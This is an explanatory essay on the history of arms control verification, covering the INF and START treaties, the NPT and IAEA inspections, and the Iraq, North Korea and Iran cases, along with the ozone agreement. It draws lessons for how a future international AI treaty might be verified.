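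### Where AI fits

Training the most capable AI models today is more like making chemical weapons in bulk, because it needs chips and electricity on a scale that outsiders can hope to detect. A finished model is more like a microbe, because anyone who has the file can easily copy it. Training may also become harder to detect over time, and so more like making biological weapons, since researchers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with less compute.

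An inspector at an AI company could take a model's weights, the internal values that training produces, which are as compact and valuable as the DNA of a drug company's engineered microbe. The purpose of work is also hard to judge in both fields. Making a vaccine against botulinum toxin requires first producing the toxin in quantity, and testing whether a model could help build a weapon requires first drawing out that ability. An agreement to stop the use of AI to create biological weapons would combine the detection problems of both fields. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls proposals for such an agreement "disconnected from reality".

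The CWC's history suggests that governments should bring AI companies into the drafting early, while the companies are still deciding what to lobby for. An AI treaty could also use a trade penalty like the CWC's. The chip export limits in the 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence would pressure countries that import chips, but would put much less pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced ones.

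## US and Soviet missile treaties

The first limits on American and Soviet long-range missiles, in 1972, involved no inspectors. Each side relied on its own monitoring systems, chiefly satellites, known as national technical means. American governments had been proposing inspections since the 1950s. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that Moscow rejected them because it feared espionage.

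The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 sharply expanded on-site inspection. According to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), the United States and the Soviet Union had the right to hold more than 340 inspections in the treaty's first full year. Their only real practice had come from the Stockholm Document, a 1986 agreement among 35 states that let four-person teams observe large military exercises. Those 35 states together held five such inspections in 1987.

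### From the crisis of 1983 to the Senate vote

The INF Treaty covered ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could hit any capital in Western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to station 572 American missiles in Europe starting in 1983, and to offer talks in the meantime. In 1981 President Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which neither side would have any such missiles. He was responding partly to huge protests in Europe, and some of his advisers liked the proposal because they expected Moscow to refuse.

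Relations were at their worst in 1983. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Later that month a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. In November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and parts of the Soviet military went on alert. Historians disagree about how dangerous this episode was. The first American missiles reached Europe the same month, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks.

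By then the nuclear freeze movement had become one of the largest protest campaigns in American history. It called for a verifiable agreement under which both superpowers would stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people rallied in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected a freeze that autumn. Reagan opposed a freeze throughout, arguing that it would lock in Soviet advantages.

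Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and the main change in 1983 was in his view of the Soviets. He wrote in his memoirs that he had been surprised to learn how many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of the United States. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech calling for dialogue. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, and that November the two men jointly declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Gorbachev described the Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986 as a warning of what nuclear war would do.

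At their Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to limit each side to 100 intermediate-range warheads, with none in Europe, and the Soviets accepted intrusive inspection in principle. The summit ended without a treaty because Gorbachev insisted on limits to Reagan's planned missile shield. On February 28, 1987, he dropped that condition for intermediate-range missiles. By July, according to the Federation of American Scientists, Moscow had also agreed in principle to exchange data and to let inspectors check its missile stocks and watch the missiles being destroyed.

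The Reagan administration had asked for the right to inspect almost any suspicious site. Once the Soviets seemed willing, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and defense companies realized that Soviet inspectors would get the same right in the United States. The administration had secrets to protect, as did later opponents of the biological weapons protocol, so it settled for visits to listed sites.

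Gorbachev and Reagan both needed domestic support for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Gorbachev gave up the SS-23 missile, although his generals said its range was below the treaty's 500-kilometer minimum. His position was stronger after May 1987, when a West German teenager landed a light plane beside Red Square and gave him grounds to dismiss the defense minister. In the United States, Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger had warned that removing the missiles would leave Europe exposed to larger Soviet armies. Senate leaders postponed the floor debate until the two foreign ministers had settled disputes over inspection details in Geneva. The Senate then approved the treaty on May 27, 1988, by 93 votes to 5. Senators found it harder to accuse Reagan of being soft on Moscow than President Carter, who had been unable to get an earlier arms treaty to a vote after the Soviet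 invasion of Afghanistan.

### Why the two sides agreed

Supporters of Reagan's policy credit the American deployments for the INF Treaty. Before 1983 the Soviet Union had hundreds of SS-20s, and the United States had nothing comparable in Europe to trade for them. The new Pershing II missiles could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes, so their removal was valuable to Moscow. The Soviets also returned to negotiations in early 1985, once it was clear that protests would not stop the deployments. But they agreed to eliminate the missiles on both sides only under Gorbachev, and a different Soviet leader might have answered the Pershings with more missiles.

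Soviet economic weakness gave Gorbachev a reason to want calmer relations with the West, but it explains less about why he agreed to the INF Treaty. The Soviet economy had been slowing since the 1970s without leading to such concessions, and intermediate-range missiles were a small part of military spending. Economic weakness also did not require him to accept foreign inspectors at Soviet missile bases, which previous leaders had refused to do.

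Public pressure influenced American arms control policy indirectly. It did not stop the deployments, and Reagan won 49 states in 1984 after opposing the freeze. But in 1983 several members of Congress made their support for the MX, a new long-range missile, depend on a more flexible American position in arms talks. Reagan had also offered the zero option partly to satisfy protesters, and it became hard to withdraw when Gorbachev accepted it.

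Fear of nuclear war helps explain why both leaders took political risks for the treaty, though the same fear had led to alerts and a walkout in 1983. Most plausibly, the deployments gave Moscow a reason to trade, protest had helped produce an attractive offer, and shared fear mattered once both countries had leaders who believed the other side was afraid too. How much each cause contributed is a matter of judgment, because historians cannot test what would have happened without it. The freeze movement suggests that a public campaign can influence a government's offers years before it changes the government's actions.

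### How inspectors checked the INF Treaty

Verification began with a data exchange. In a memorandum attached to the treaty, each side listed its missiles, launchers and support equipment, with their locations and dimensions. The Soviet list covered 130 sites, some in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and the American list covered 31, all in the United States and Western Europe.

Teams of ten then had 60 days, from July 1, 1988, to check the lists against what was at the sites. American teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, and Soviet teams carried out 31. Together they recorded 7,681 items. According to Harahan, a separate American team visited six Soviet sites, chose one missile of each type at random, and weighed and measured it. Later inspectors used these measurements to tell a banned missile from a permitted one.

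Crews then burned, crushed, cut up or blew up the missiles while inspectors from the other side watched, and the leaders of both teams signed a report after each visit. By the deadline of June 1, 1991, the two countries had eliminated 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Each country could remove and keep the nuclear warheads before destroying its missiles. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) explains that arms control treaties have focused on missiles and bombers because they are relatively easy to observe, while checking warheads would expose secrets.

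Each side could also keep up to 30 resident inspectors outside one factory in the other country. On July 2, 1988, 24 Americans moved to Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union had assembled the SS-20, and 21 Soviets moved to Magna, Utah, where an American company had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. For up to 13 years, inspectors could watch the gates around the clock and patrol the fence, but they could not go inside.

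Votkinsk needed this attention because it still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty permitted. The SS-20 and the SS-25 looked alike in their transport containers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the solution, a detector that measured neutrons from a missile's warheads. The SS-20 had three warheads and the SS-25 had one, so their readings differed. Inspectors at missile bases used the detector to identify the type without opening the missile.

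Under the INF Treaty, inspectors visited only declared sites. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, the first head of the American inspection agency, said that INF was not an "anytime/anywhere regime". Each side had to rely on satellites and other intelligence to find anything hidden, so each promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means. The Soviets also had to open the roofs of SS-25 shelters on request so that satellites could see inside.

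A total ban was easier to verify than a cap, which would have required each side to count the missiles that the other was allowed to keep. Baker points out that a state that wanted to keep or improve a banned missile would need to test it, and one flight at a forbidden range would reveal a violation.

In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had two dozen SS-23 missiles, which Moscow had not mentioned during the treaty negotiations. Soviet officials replied that they had transferred the missiles before the treaty, and the East European countries that owned SS-23s eventually destroyed them. The number was small, but inspectors had been working in East Germany since 1988 without finding the missiles.

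### What START and New START added

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed in 1991, applied these methods to long-range missiles, submarines and bombers. It limited these weapons instead of banning them, so inspectors had to keep counting them for as long as the treaty was in force.

| | INF | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1988–2019 | 1994–2009 | 2011–2026 |
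| Main limit | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules | 1,550 deployed warheads under the treaty's counting rules |
| Resident inspectors at factories | Yes, until 2001 | Yes | No |
| How inspectors dealt with warheads | They did not count them | Checked that a missile carried no more than its type's assigned number | Counted those on a selected missile |

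START I also restricted how states could hide missile tests. It banned jamming or encrypting the performance data that a missile radios back in flight, with 11 exceptions a year. But neither government would risk its deterrent to preserve the treaty, so in a crisis either side could suspend almost the whole inspection system while it scattered its missiles and bombers to protect them from attack.

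New START, which Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed in 2010, simplified verification. It gave each missile an identifying number and allowed 18 inspections a year. It dropped the resident inspectors, who had reportedly cost a lot and found little. It kept some exchange of flight-test data, though the chief American negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, suggested this was only because senators mistakenly thought the data useful for verification.

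Inspectors still worked under tight restrictions. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) explains that New START allowed only simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. Inspectors had to send their equipment ahead for approval, and the host could spend eight hours partly taking it apart. These rules protected the host from spying but gave inspectors little protection against a host that had tampered with the counter's software. That weakness would matter more if a future treaty required inspectors to measure warheads directly.

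In 2002, between the two START treaties, the United States and Russia signed a short agreement to reduce their nuclear arsenals, with no verification provisions of its own. American intelligence agencies doubted they could confirm Russian compliance once START I expired, but expected Russia to make the cuts anyway because its old arsenal was expensive to maintain. The agreement fits Downs and colleagues' account of treaties that states obey because complying requires little of them.

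### The 9M729 missile

INF inspections ended on June 1, 2001, as the treaty had provided. After that, each side relied on its own intelligence to check compliance. In 2013 American officials told Russia that they suspected it of testing a forbidden cruise missile, and in 2014 they made the accusation public. They later identified the missile as the 9M729.

The INF Treaty let the two countries test missiles meant for ships or aircraft at ranges over 500 kilometers if they used a fixed launcher. In 2018 the US director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, said that Russia had first flown the 9M729 missile well beyond 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, and had then flown it a shorter distance from a mobile one. Each test could pass as legal, but together, he said, they allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Russia said that the missile could fly only 480 kilometers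 and accused the United States of its own violations, including missile-defense launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire cruise missiles.

The United States was slow to detect the program, which American officials dated to the late 2000s, but did so several years before Russia deployed the missile around the start of 2017. Baker counts this as the only allegation of a serious secret violation under INF, START I or New START, and tentatively judges that American monitoring was adequate. More inspections would probably not have found the missile sooner, because inspectors had only ever visited declared sites.

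The response was much weaker. The Obama administration raised the matter with Moscow repeatedly and called a meeting of the treaty's dispute commission. The Trump administration put export restrictions on two Russian companies in late 2017. Russia kept deploying the missile. The United States suspended its treaty obligations in February 2019 and withdrew that August.

Withdrawing from the INF Treaty was the penalty that the theory of repeated games recommends, but ending a treaty punishes only a state that wants to keep it. Vladimir Putin had complained since 2007 that INF barred Russia from weapons its neighbors were free to build. Once the treaty was gone, Russia could deploy the 9M729 missile openly. The United States also had a reason to leave, since China, which was not a party, had built a large force of intermediate-range missiles. In the 1980s, by contrast, Washington had missiles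 in Europe that Moscow wanted removed. A similar deployment after 2014 might have given Russia a reason to give up the 9M729, though few European governments would have welcomed it.

### The end of New START

Russia announced its main breach of New START, so the United States did not need satellites to detect it. Both sides had stopped inspections in 2020 because of Covid. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, and in January 2023 the State Department formally found Russia in noncompliance. Putin suspended Russia's participation the next month. According to PBS's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*, he said that Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine.

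New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two sides were supposed to settle disputes, had not met since October 2021 and could act only by consensus. The United States withheld data in return and, as Wasil and colleagues report, revoked Russian inspectors' visas. The Vienna Convention permits reciprocal steps of this kind, but Russia had already decided that it could do without inspections. Both governments said they would stay within the numerical limits.

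Confidence in those limits then declined. The US compliance report for 2024, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes in *The Aftermath*, stated that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of the year. Satellites can count silos and submarines but cannot detect how many warheads are inside a missile, which inspectors had been able to check.

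New START allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia had used in 2021. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep observing its limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia promised to respect the limits only as long as the United States did. American officials wanted a new agreement that would also cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. China declined to join disarmament talks.

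Both countries have spare warheads that they could load onto existing missiles, a form of breakout. Gottemoeller told a Senate committee in February that Russia could get ahead in a race to do this if the United States ignored Putin's offer and began adding warheads.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. They repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, but set no timetable and announced no talks on limits. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Xi did not repeat China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before it would negotiate, a possible opening, as the Arms Control Association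 notes in *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump said that Chinese officials had asked him whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons, and that this would be hard for him.

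## The nuclear non-proliferation system

The missile treaties bound two states that already had large arsenals. Most states have no nuclear weapons, and a separate system of promises and inspections aims to keep them from acquiring any. This system began after a more ambitious plan to put all dangerous nuclear work under international control had failed.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. On June 14 its negotiator, Bernard Baruch, told a new UN commission that the United States would give them up on certain conditions. An international authority would control the world's uranium, run every plant that could make bomb material in dangerous amounts, and license safer work such as research reactors. Baruch argued in his speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946) that this would make inspection easier. If only the authority could lawfully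 run a dangerous plant, any such plant run by anyone else would be an obvious violation, and inspectors would not have to work out its purpose.

Baruch had taken most of this from a State Department study, the Acheson-Lilienthal report. According to OSTI, an office of the US Energy Department, the study deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch insisted on fixed penalties for offenses such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material or seizing one of the authority's plants. Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. Baruch estimated that a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate.

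Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that reversed the order. States would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy them all within three months, as Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021) recounts. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto. It had few allies in the UN and could expect to lose most votes on punishment.

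Moscow did soften its position on inspection. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes a letter from a Soviet scientific adviser, who warned that his country's position was weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but he wanted them inside the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. On December 30 the commission adopted Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan then failed in the Security Council.

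The two governments could not agree on who should take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up control of its uranium while the United States still had bombs. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports the Soviet view that talks could not be fair while the United States kept them. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether other countries were building them. Dividing the process into stages, as Baruch suggested, would have reduced each risk. But the Americans would have kept their knowledge of how to build a bomb throughout, and Congress passed a law that August forbidding officials to share nuclear secrets even with Britain.

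A better sequence probably would not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The Soviet Union carried out its first test in 1949.

### An unequal bargain

By the end of 1964 Britain, France and China had also tested nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, but neither wanted more nuclear powers, and Moscow particularly feared a West German bomb. Together they drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970.

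The NPT allows the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 to keep their weapons. These states promise not to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, and in return they may share in civilian nuclear technology. Any member may leave on three months' notice, under an exit clause like the one in the US-Soviet arms treaties.

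West German and Japanese companies worried that inspectors would learn commercial secrets and slow down their plants, while American competitors would avoid inspection. In 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to inspection as well, and negotiators later confined routine inspections to agreed points in declared plants. Even so, West Germany ratified the treaty only in 1975 and Japan in 1976. Both countries also had American military protection, which reduced their need for their own nuclear weapons.

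India, Israel and Pakistan refused to join the NPT, which India called discriminatory, and all three built nuclear weapons. Still, Baker counts only ten states today that have not committed by treaty to forgo nuclear weapons, including the five that the NPT allows to have them.

### How inspectors account for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, checks these promises. Each state declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where, and inspectors compare the declaration with their own measurements.

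Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships out 60. It should have 80 kilograms left. If inspectors measure 79.7, the missing 0.3 kilograms might be measurement error or residue in the pipes. The IAEA assumes that about 8 kilograms could be enough for a bomb, so the gap would not be alarming by itself. At a plant that handled 8,000 kilograms a year, however, a 1% error would be 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved material between visits. They visit more often where the material needs less processing for use in a weapon, because a state could make a bomb from it sooner.

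If the IAEA's 35-member board finds that a state has broken its obligations, it can report the state to the Security Council, but the agency cannot punish the state.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

This accounting works only for material and sites that inspectors know about. Iraq was an NPT member, and inspectors regularly checked the reactor fuel at its main nuclear center, Tuwaitha. In other buildings there, Iraqi scientists secretly worked on ways to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that can fuel a bomb. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash program to turn its inspected fuel into a bomb within months, but the Gulf War interrupted it.

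The Security Council then gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of a team photographing trucks loaded with enrichment equipment. The inspectors got the photographs, and over the following years the IAEA dismantled the program.

This narrow escape persuaded governments to accept much stronger inspections, as Baker explains. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each state can choose to adopt. States that adopt it declare their uranium mines, nuclear research and factories that make enrichment equipment, as well as their nuclear material. Inspectors can visit undeclared locations, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. They still need to know where to look, and often depend on tips from national intelligence agencies.

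Baker finds no known major failure by inspectors in states where the Additional Protocol applies, although inspectors under the older rules repeatedly missed secret plants. The comparison probably overstates the protocol's effectiveness, because a state that plans to cheat has good reason not to adopt it. North Korea never did, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

### Enforcement in three countries

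| | Iraq | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a breach | Secret enrichment program, found after the 1991 war | Plutonium samples in 1992 that contradicted its declaration | Secret nuclear sites, exposed by an opposition group in 2002 |
| Main enforcers | US-led coalition, Security Council | United States, later the Security Council | Security Council, United States, European governments, Israel |
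| Means | Embargo, forced inspections, invasion in 2003 | Threat of air strikes, then aid, then sanctions | Sanctions, a deal in 2015, then bombing |
| Outcome by late 2026 | Program ended in the 1990s | Nuclear arsenal | No known bomb, but uranium that inspectors cannot check |

Inspectors were most effective in Iraq after its 1991 defeat, but their accurate findings did not prevent the 2003 invasion. IAEA inspectors returned in autumn 2002 and reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. The United States invaded anyway, partly on the grounds that Iraq had revived the program, and found that it had not. A state that expects punishment whatever inspectors report has less reason to let them in.

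Inspectors in North Korea detected cheating early. The government said it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but chemical analysis pointed to several occasions. In 1993 the government refused a special inspection and announced that it would leave the NPT, then suspended its withdrawal. The Clinton administration prepared plans to bomb the reactor at Yongbyon, but a war could have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul, which lies within range of North Korean artillery. Instead, the two governments made a deal in 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium work in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors.

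That deal collapsed in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment program. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions and tightened them several times, but China never cut off the trade that keeps the North Korean economy going. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that reported on sanctions violations.

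CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that North Korea is the only country to have left the NPT, and that no country has built a nuclear weapon while under the treaty and its inspections. However, North Korea prepared to build its bomb while it was still a member.

Punishment also depends on who breaks the rules. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, and the IAEA's board expressed concern but did not report the country to the Security Council. Kaplow (2015) argues that governments look at the other security agreements a violator has joined to judge its intentions and to predict whether punishment would work and what drawbacks it would have. South Korea was a member in good standing and an American ally, so its case fits this argument, though it also fits the simpler explanation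 that governments protect their allies.

### Iran from the 2015 deal to the 2026 war

The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and several rounds of UN sanctions followed. In 2015 Iran accepted extensive inspections and strict limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. American officials estimated that the limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to make enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. President Trump withdrew from the deal and restored American sanctions in 2018, although IAEA reports showed that Iran was complying. Iran kept to the limits for about another year and then began to exceed them.

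The 2015 Iran nuclear deal included a way around the veto that Baruch had wanted to abolish. If one of the parties complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto continued relief, so none could prevent the sanctions from returning on its own. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September, although Russia and China refused to recognize them.

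On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites soon afterward. The IAEA last estimated that, as of June 13, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA can no longer establish the stockpile's size or location. Iran has let inspectors into some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but has kept them out of the bombed ones.

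The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire in April. In June Trump and Iran's president signed a memorandum. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) sets out its terms. Iran repeated its promise never to build nuclear weapons and agreed in principle to settle the future of its enriched uranium, at a minimum by diluting it under IAEA supervision. The United States promised to end all its sanctions. The two sides gave themselves an extendable 60 days to negotiate the rest, but they were exchanging fire again within about two weeks.

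Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) reports that the IAEA's board demanded access to the bombed sites without referring Iran to the Security Council. The board later referred Iran on September 9, by 23 votes to 3, but Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any new Security Council measures. Iran said the strikes had made safe access to the sites impossible. It offered to resume inspections only as part of a wider agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In November, the IAEA noted regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where it believes Iran is storing enriched uranium, and asked for access as soon as possible.

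Trump said on November 12 that the United States did not need a deal. Vice President JD Vance had just blamed the war for the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) predicts that opposition in both parties will discourage further escalation. If so, domestic politics limits military enforcement much as it limits treaty-making.

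The strikes damaged Iran's enrichment plants and may have delayed a bomb, as their supporters wanted. They also left IAEA inspectors unable to say, by late 2026, how much highly enriched uranium Iran had declared or where it was, both of which they could say before June 2025. Other governments may also notice that the United States and Israel bombed Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, while North Korea built an arsenal and has not been attacked.

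### Whether the treaty or the threat of sanctions prevented more bombs

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many officials predicted in the 1960s. The selection problem that Downs and colleagues raise makes it hard to tell how much the NPT contributed, because states that did not want the bomb had the least reason to stay out. South Africa joined in 1991 after dismantling six bombs it had built in secret. Argentina and Brazil joined later in the decade, after ending their own military nuclear programs.

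Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, try to correct for this selection. They use states' records of joining other treaties to estimate how willing each was to accept such commitments, and compare NPT members with non-members that were similarly willing. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. However, the correction depends on how well the estimate captures a state's intentions. A government could be keen on treaties in general and still want a bomb, or could change its mind about the bomb just before it joined the NPT. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* notes that 13 quantitative studies have reached differing results, and asks whether statistics can isolate the treaty's effect. Almost every state is now a member, which leaves few non-members for comparison.

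*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) examines whether the threat of American sanctions deters states from seeking nuclear weapons. It combines statistics on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 with a list of American sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that made a state seeking a bomb much more likely to lose American aid. After that, sanctions did not stop programs already under way, but states that depended heavily on the United States became less likely to start one. The states that went ahead were mostly isolated and had little to lose, so the sanctions the United States actually imposed usually failed, and counting only those cases would leave out the states that the threat had deterred.

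Miller's explanation is plausible, but states that depended on the United States often had American protection too, which also gave them less need for a bomb. The timing of the laws supports his explanation, because American protection predated them. So do the histories of South Korea and Taiwan, which had both started weapons programs and gave them up under American pressure.

Such threats work only if a state that complies can expect to escape punishment. Miller (2019) recommends giving a government prompt and meaningful sanctions relief once it agrees to a deal. A reviewer of his work for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, cites Trump's exit from the 2015 Iran nuclear deal as a sign of how tempting it is for presidents to abandon commitments made by a president of the other party.

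### Could two powers impose a similar bargain on AI?

An AI treaty modeled on the NPT would let the United States and China keep developing the most capable systems, while other states agreed not to build their own. The two rivals could both want this without trusting each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the 1960s. But the NPT did not restrain the two superpowers. The world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from roughly 38,000 when the treaty took effect to about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, and almost all of them were American or Soviet. An AI equivalent might likewise restrain other states without slowing competition between the United States and China.

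Other states would also want something in return. Wasil and colleagues suggest offering access to safe AI applications, much as the IAEA supports civilian nuclear energy. Such access could make enforcement easier. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, finds that states with civilian nuclear programs are no more likely than others to seek weapons, partly because those programs attract monitoring and give the state more to lose from sanctions. But foreign governments would also see that access makes them more vulnerable to sanctions, and might not want to depend on Washington or Beijing for a technology used throughout their economies. They would also be giving up more than NPT members did. A country can run power stations without uranium rich enough for a bomb, but the AI systems with the greatest economic value may be the same ones a treaty would restrict.

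India's history suggests how a large country might respond to such an offer. India stayed outside the NPT, tested weapons in 1998 and faced American sanctions. Within a decade the United States wanted India as a partner and persuaded other nuclear suppliers to exempt it from their trade restrictions.

The larger difference for inspectors is that an AI model, unlike nuclear material, can be copied. A good enough measurement will show that 8 kilograms of plutonium have been taken from a store, but copying a model leaves the original where it was, so the inspectors' records still balance. Disarmament is also harder to confirm, because a state can hand over or dilute its uranium, but nobody can be sure of having deleted every copy of a file.

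Chips are more like uranium because inspectors can count them, and a copied model is of limited use without enough chips to run it. Baker estimates that inspecting large AI data centers would cost about as much as governments already accept for nuclear inspections, or less, if engineers first develop secure ways to check what the chips are doing. He also notes that nuclear inspections began with research reactors and expanded as governments gained experience. There may be less time for this with AI, because once a dangerous model has spread, inspectors could not dismantle it as they dismantled Iraq's nuclear program.

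## The ozone and climate agreements

Environmental treaties mostly have to change what private companies do, as an AI treaty would, whereas governments own most of the weapons that arms treaties limit. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best-known success. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reports that member countries have phased out 99.5% of these chemicals. The climate agreements reached at Kyoto in 1997 and Paris in 2015 involved many of the same governments, but the world emits far more carbon dioxide today than it did in 1997.

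### The ozone hole

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, nontoxic gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere, so each country's emissions put every other country at risk.

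For a decade scientists could not agree on the size of the problem. The US National Academy of Sciences first predicted an eventual ozone loss of about 16%, then lowered its estimate to between 2% and 4% in the early 1980s. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss over Antarctica that no model had predicted. The "hole" alarmed the public as a gradual decline had not. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists were still debating whether chlorine had caused the hole. Almost immediately afterward, aircraft measurements provided strong evidence that it had.

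The first version of the protocol required countries to cut CFC production by only about half by the end of the century. In 1990, with firmer evidence, governments agreed to end production by 2000. Such changes were fairly easy under the protocol because a large majority of members could, without a new round of ratification, tighten the limits on chemicals it already covered.

The United States also had unusually strong reasons of its own to act. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit Americans far more than it cost them, even if other countries did nothing. The Senate approved the protocol by 83 votes to 0.

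### Why DuPont changed its position

Fewer than six large companies dominated CFC production. The largest, the American company DuPont, had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity. In the 1970s DuPont fought regulation, warning that industries tied to CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. In a 1986 position statement, DuPont said it had believed there was time for more research because the theory predicted only gradual damage and world production was not growing. That September it announced its support for international limits. In March 1988 it said it would stop making CFCs, though the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* noted that it gave no timetable.

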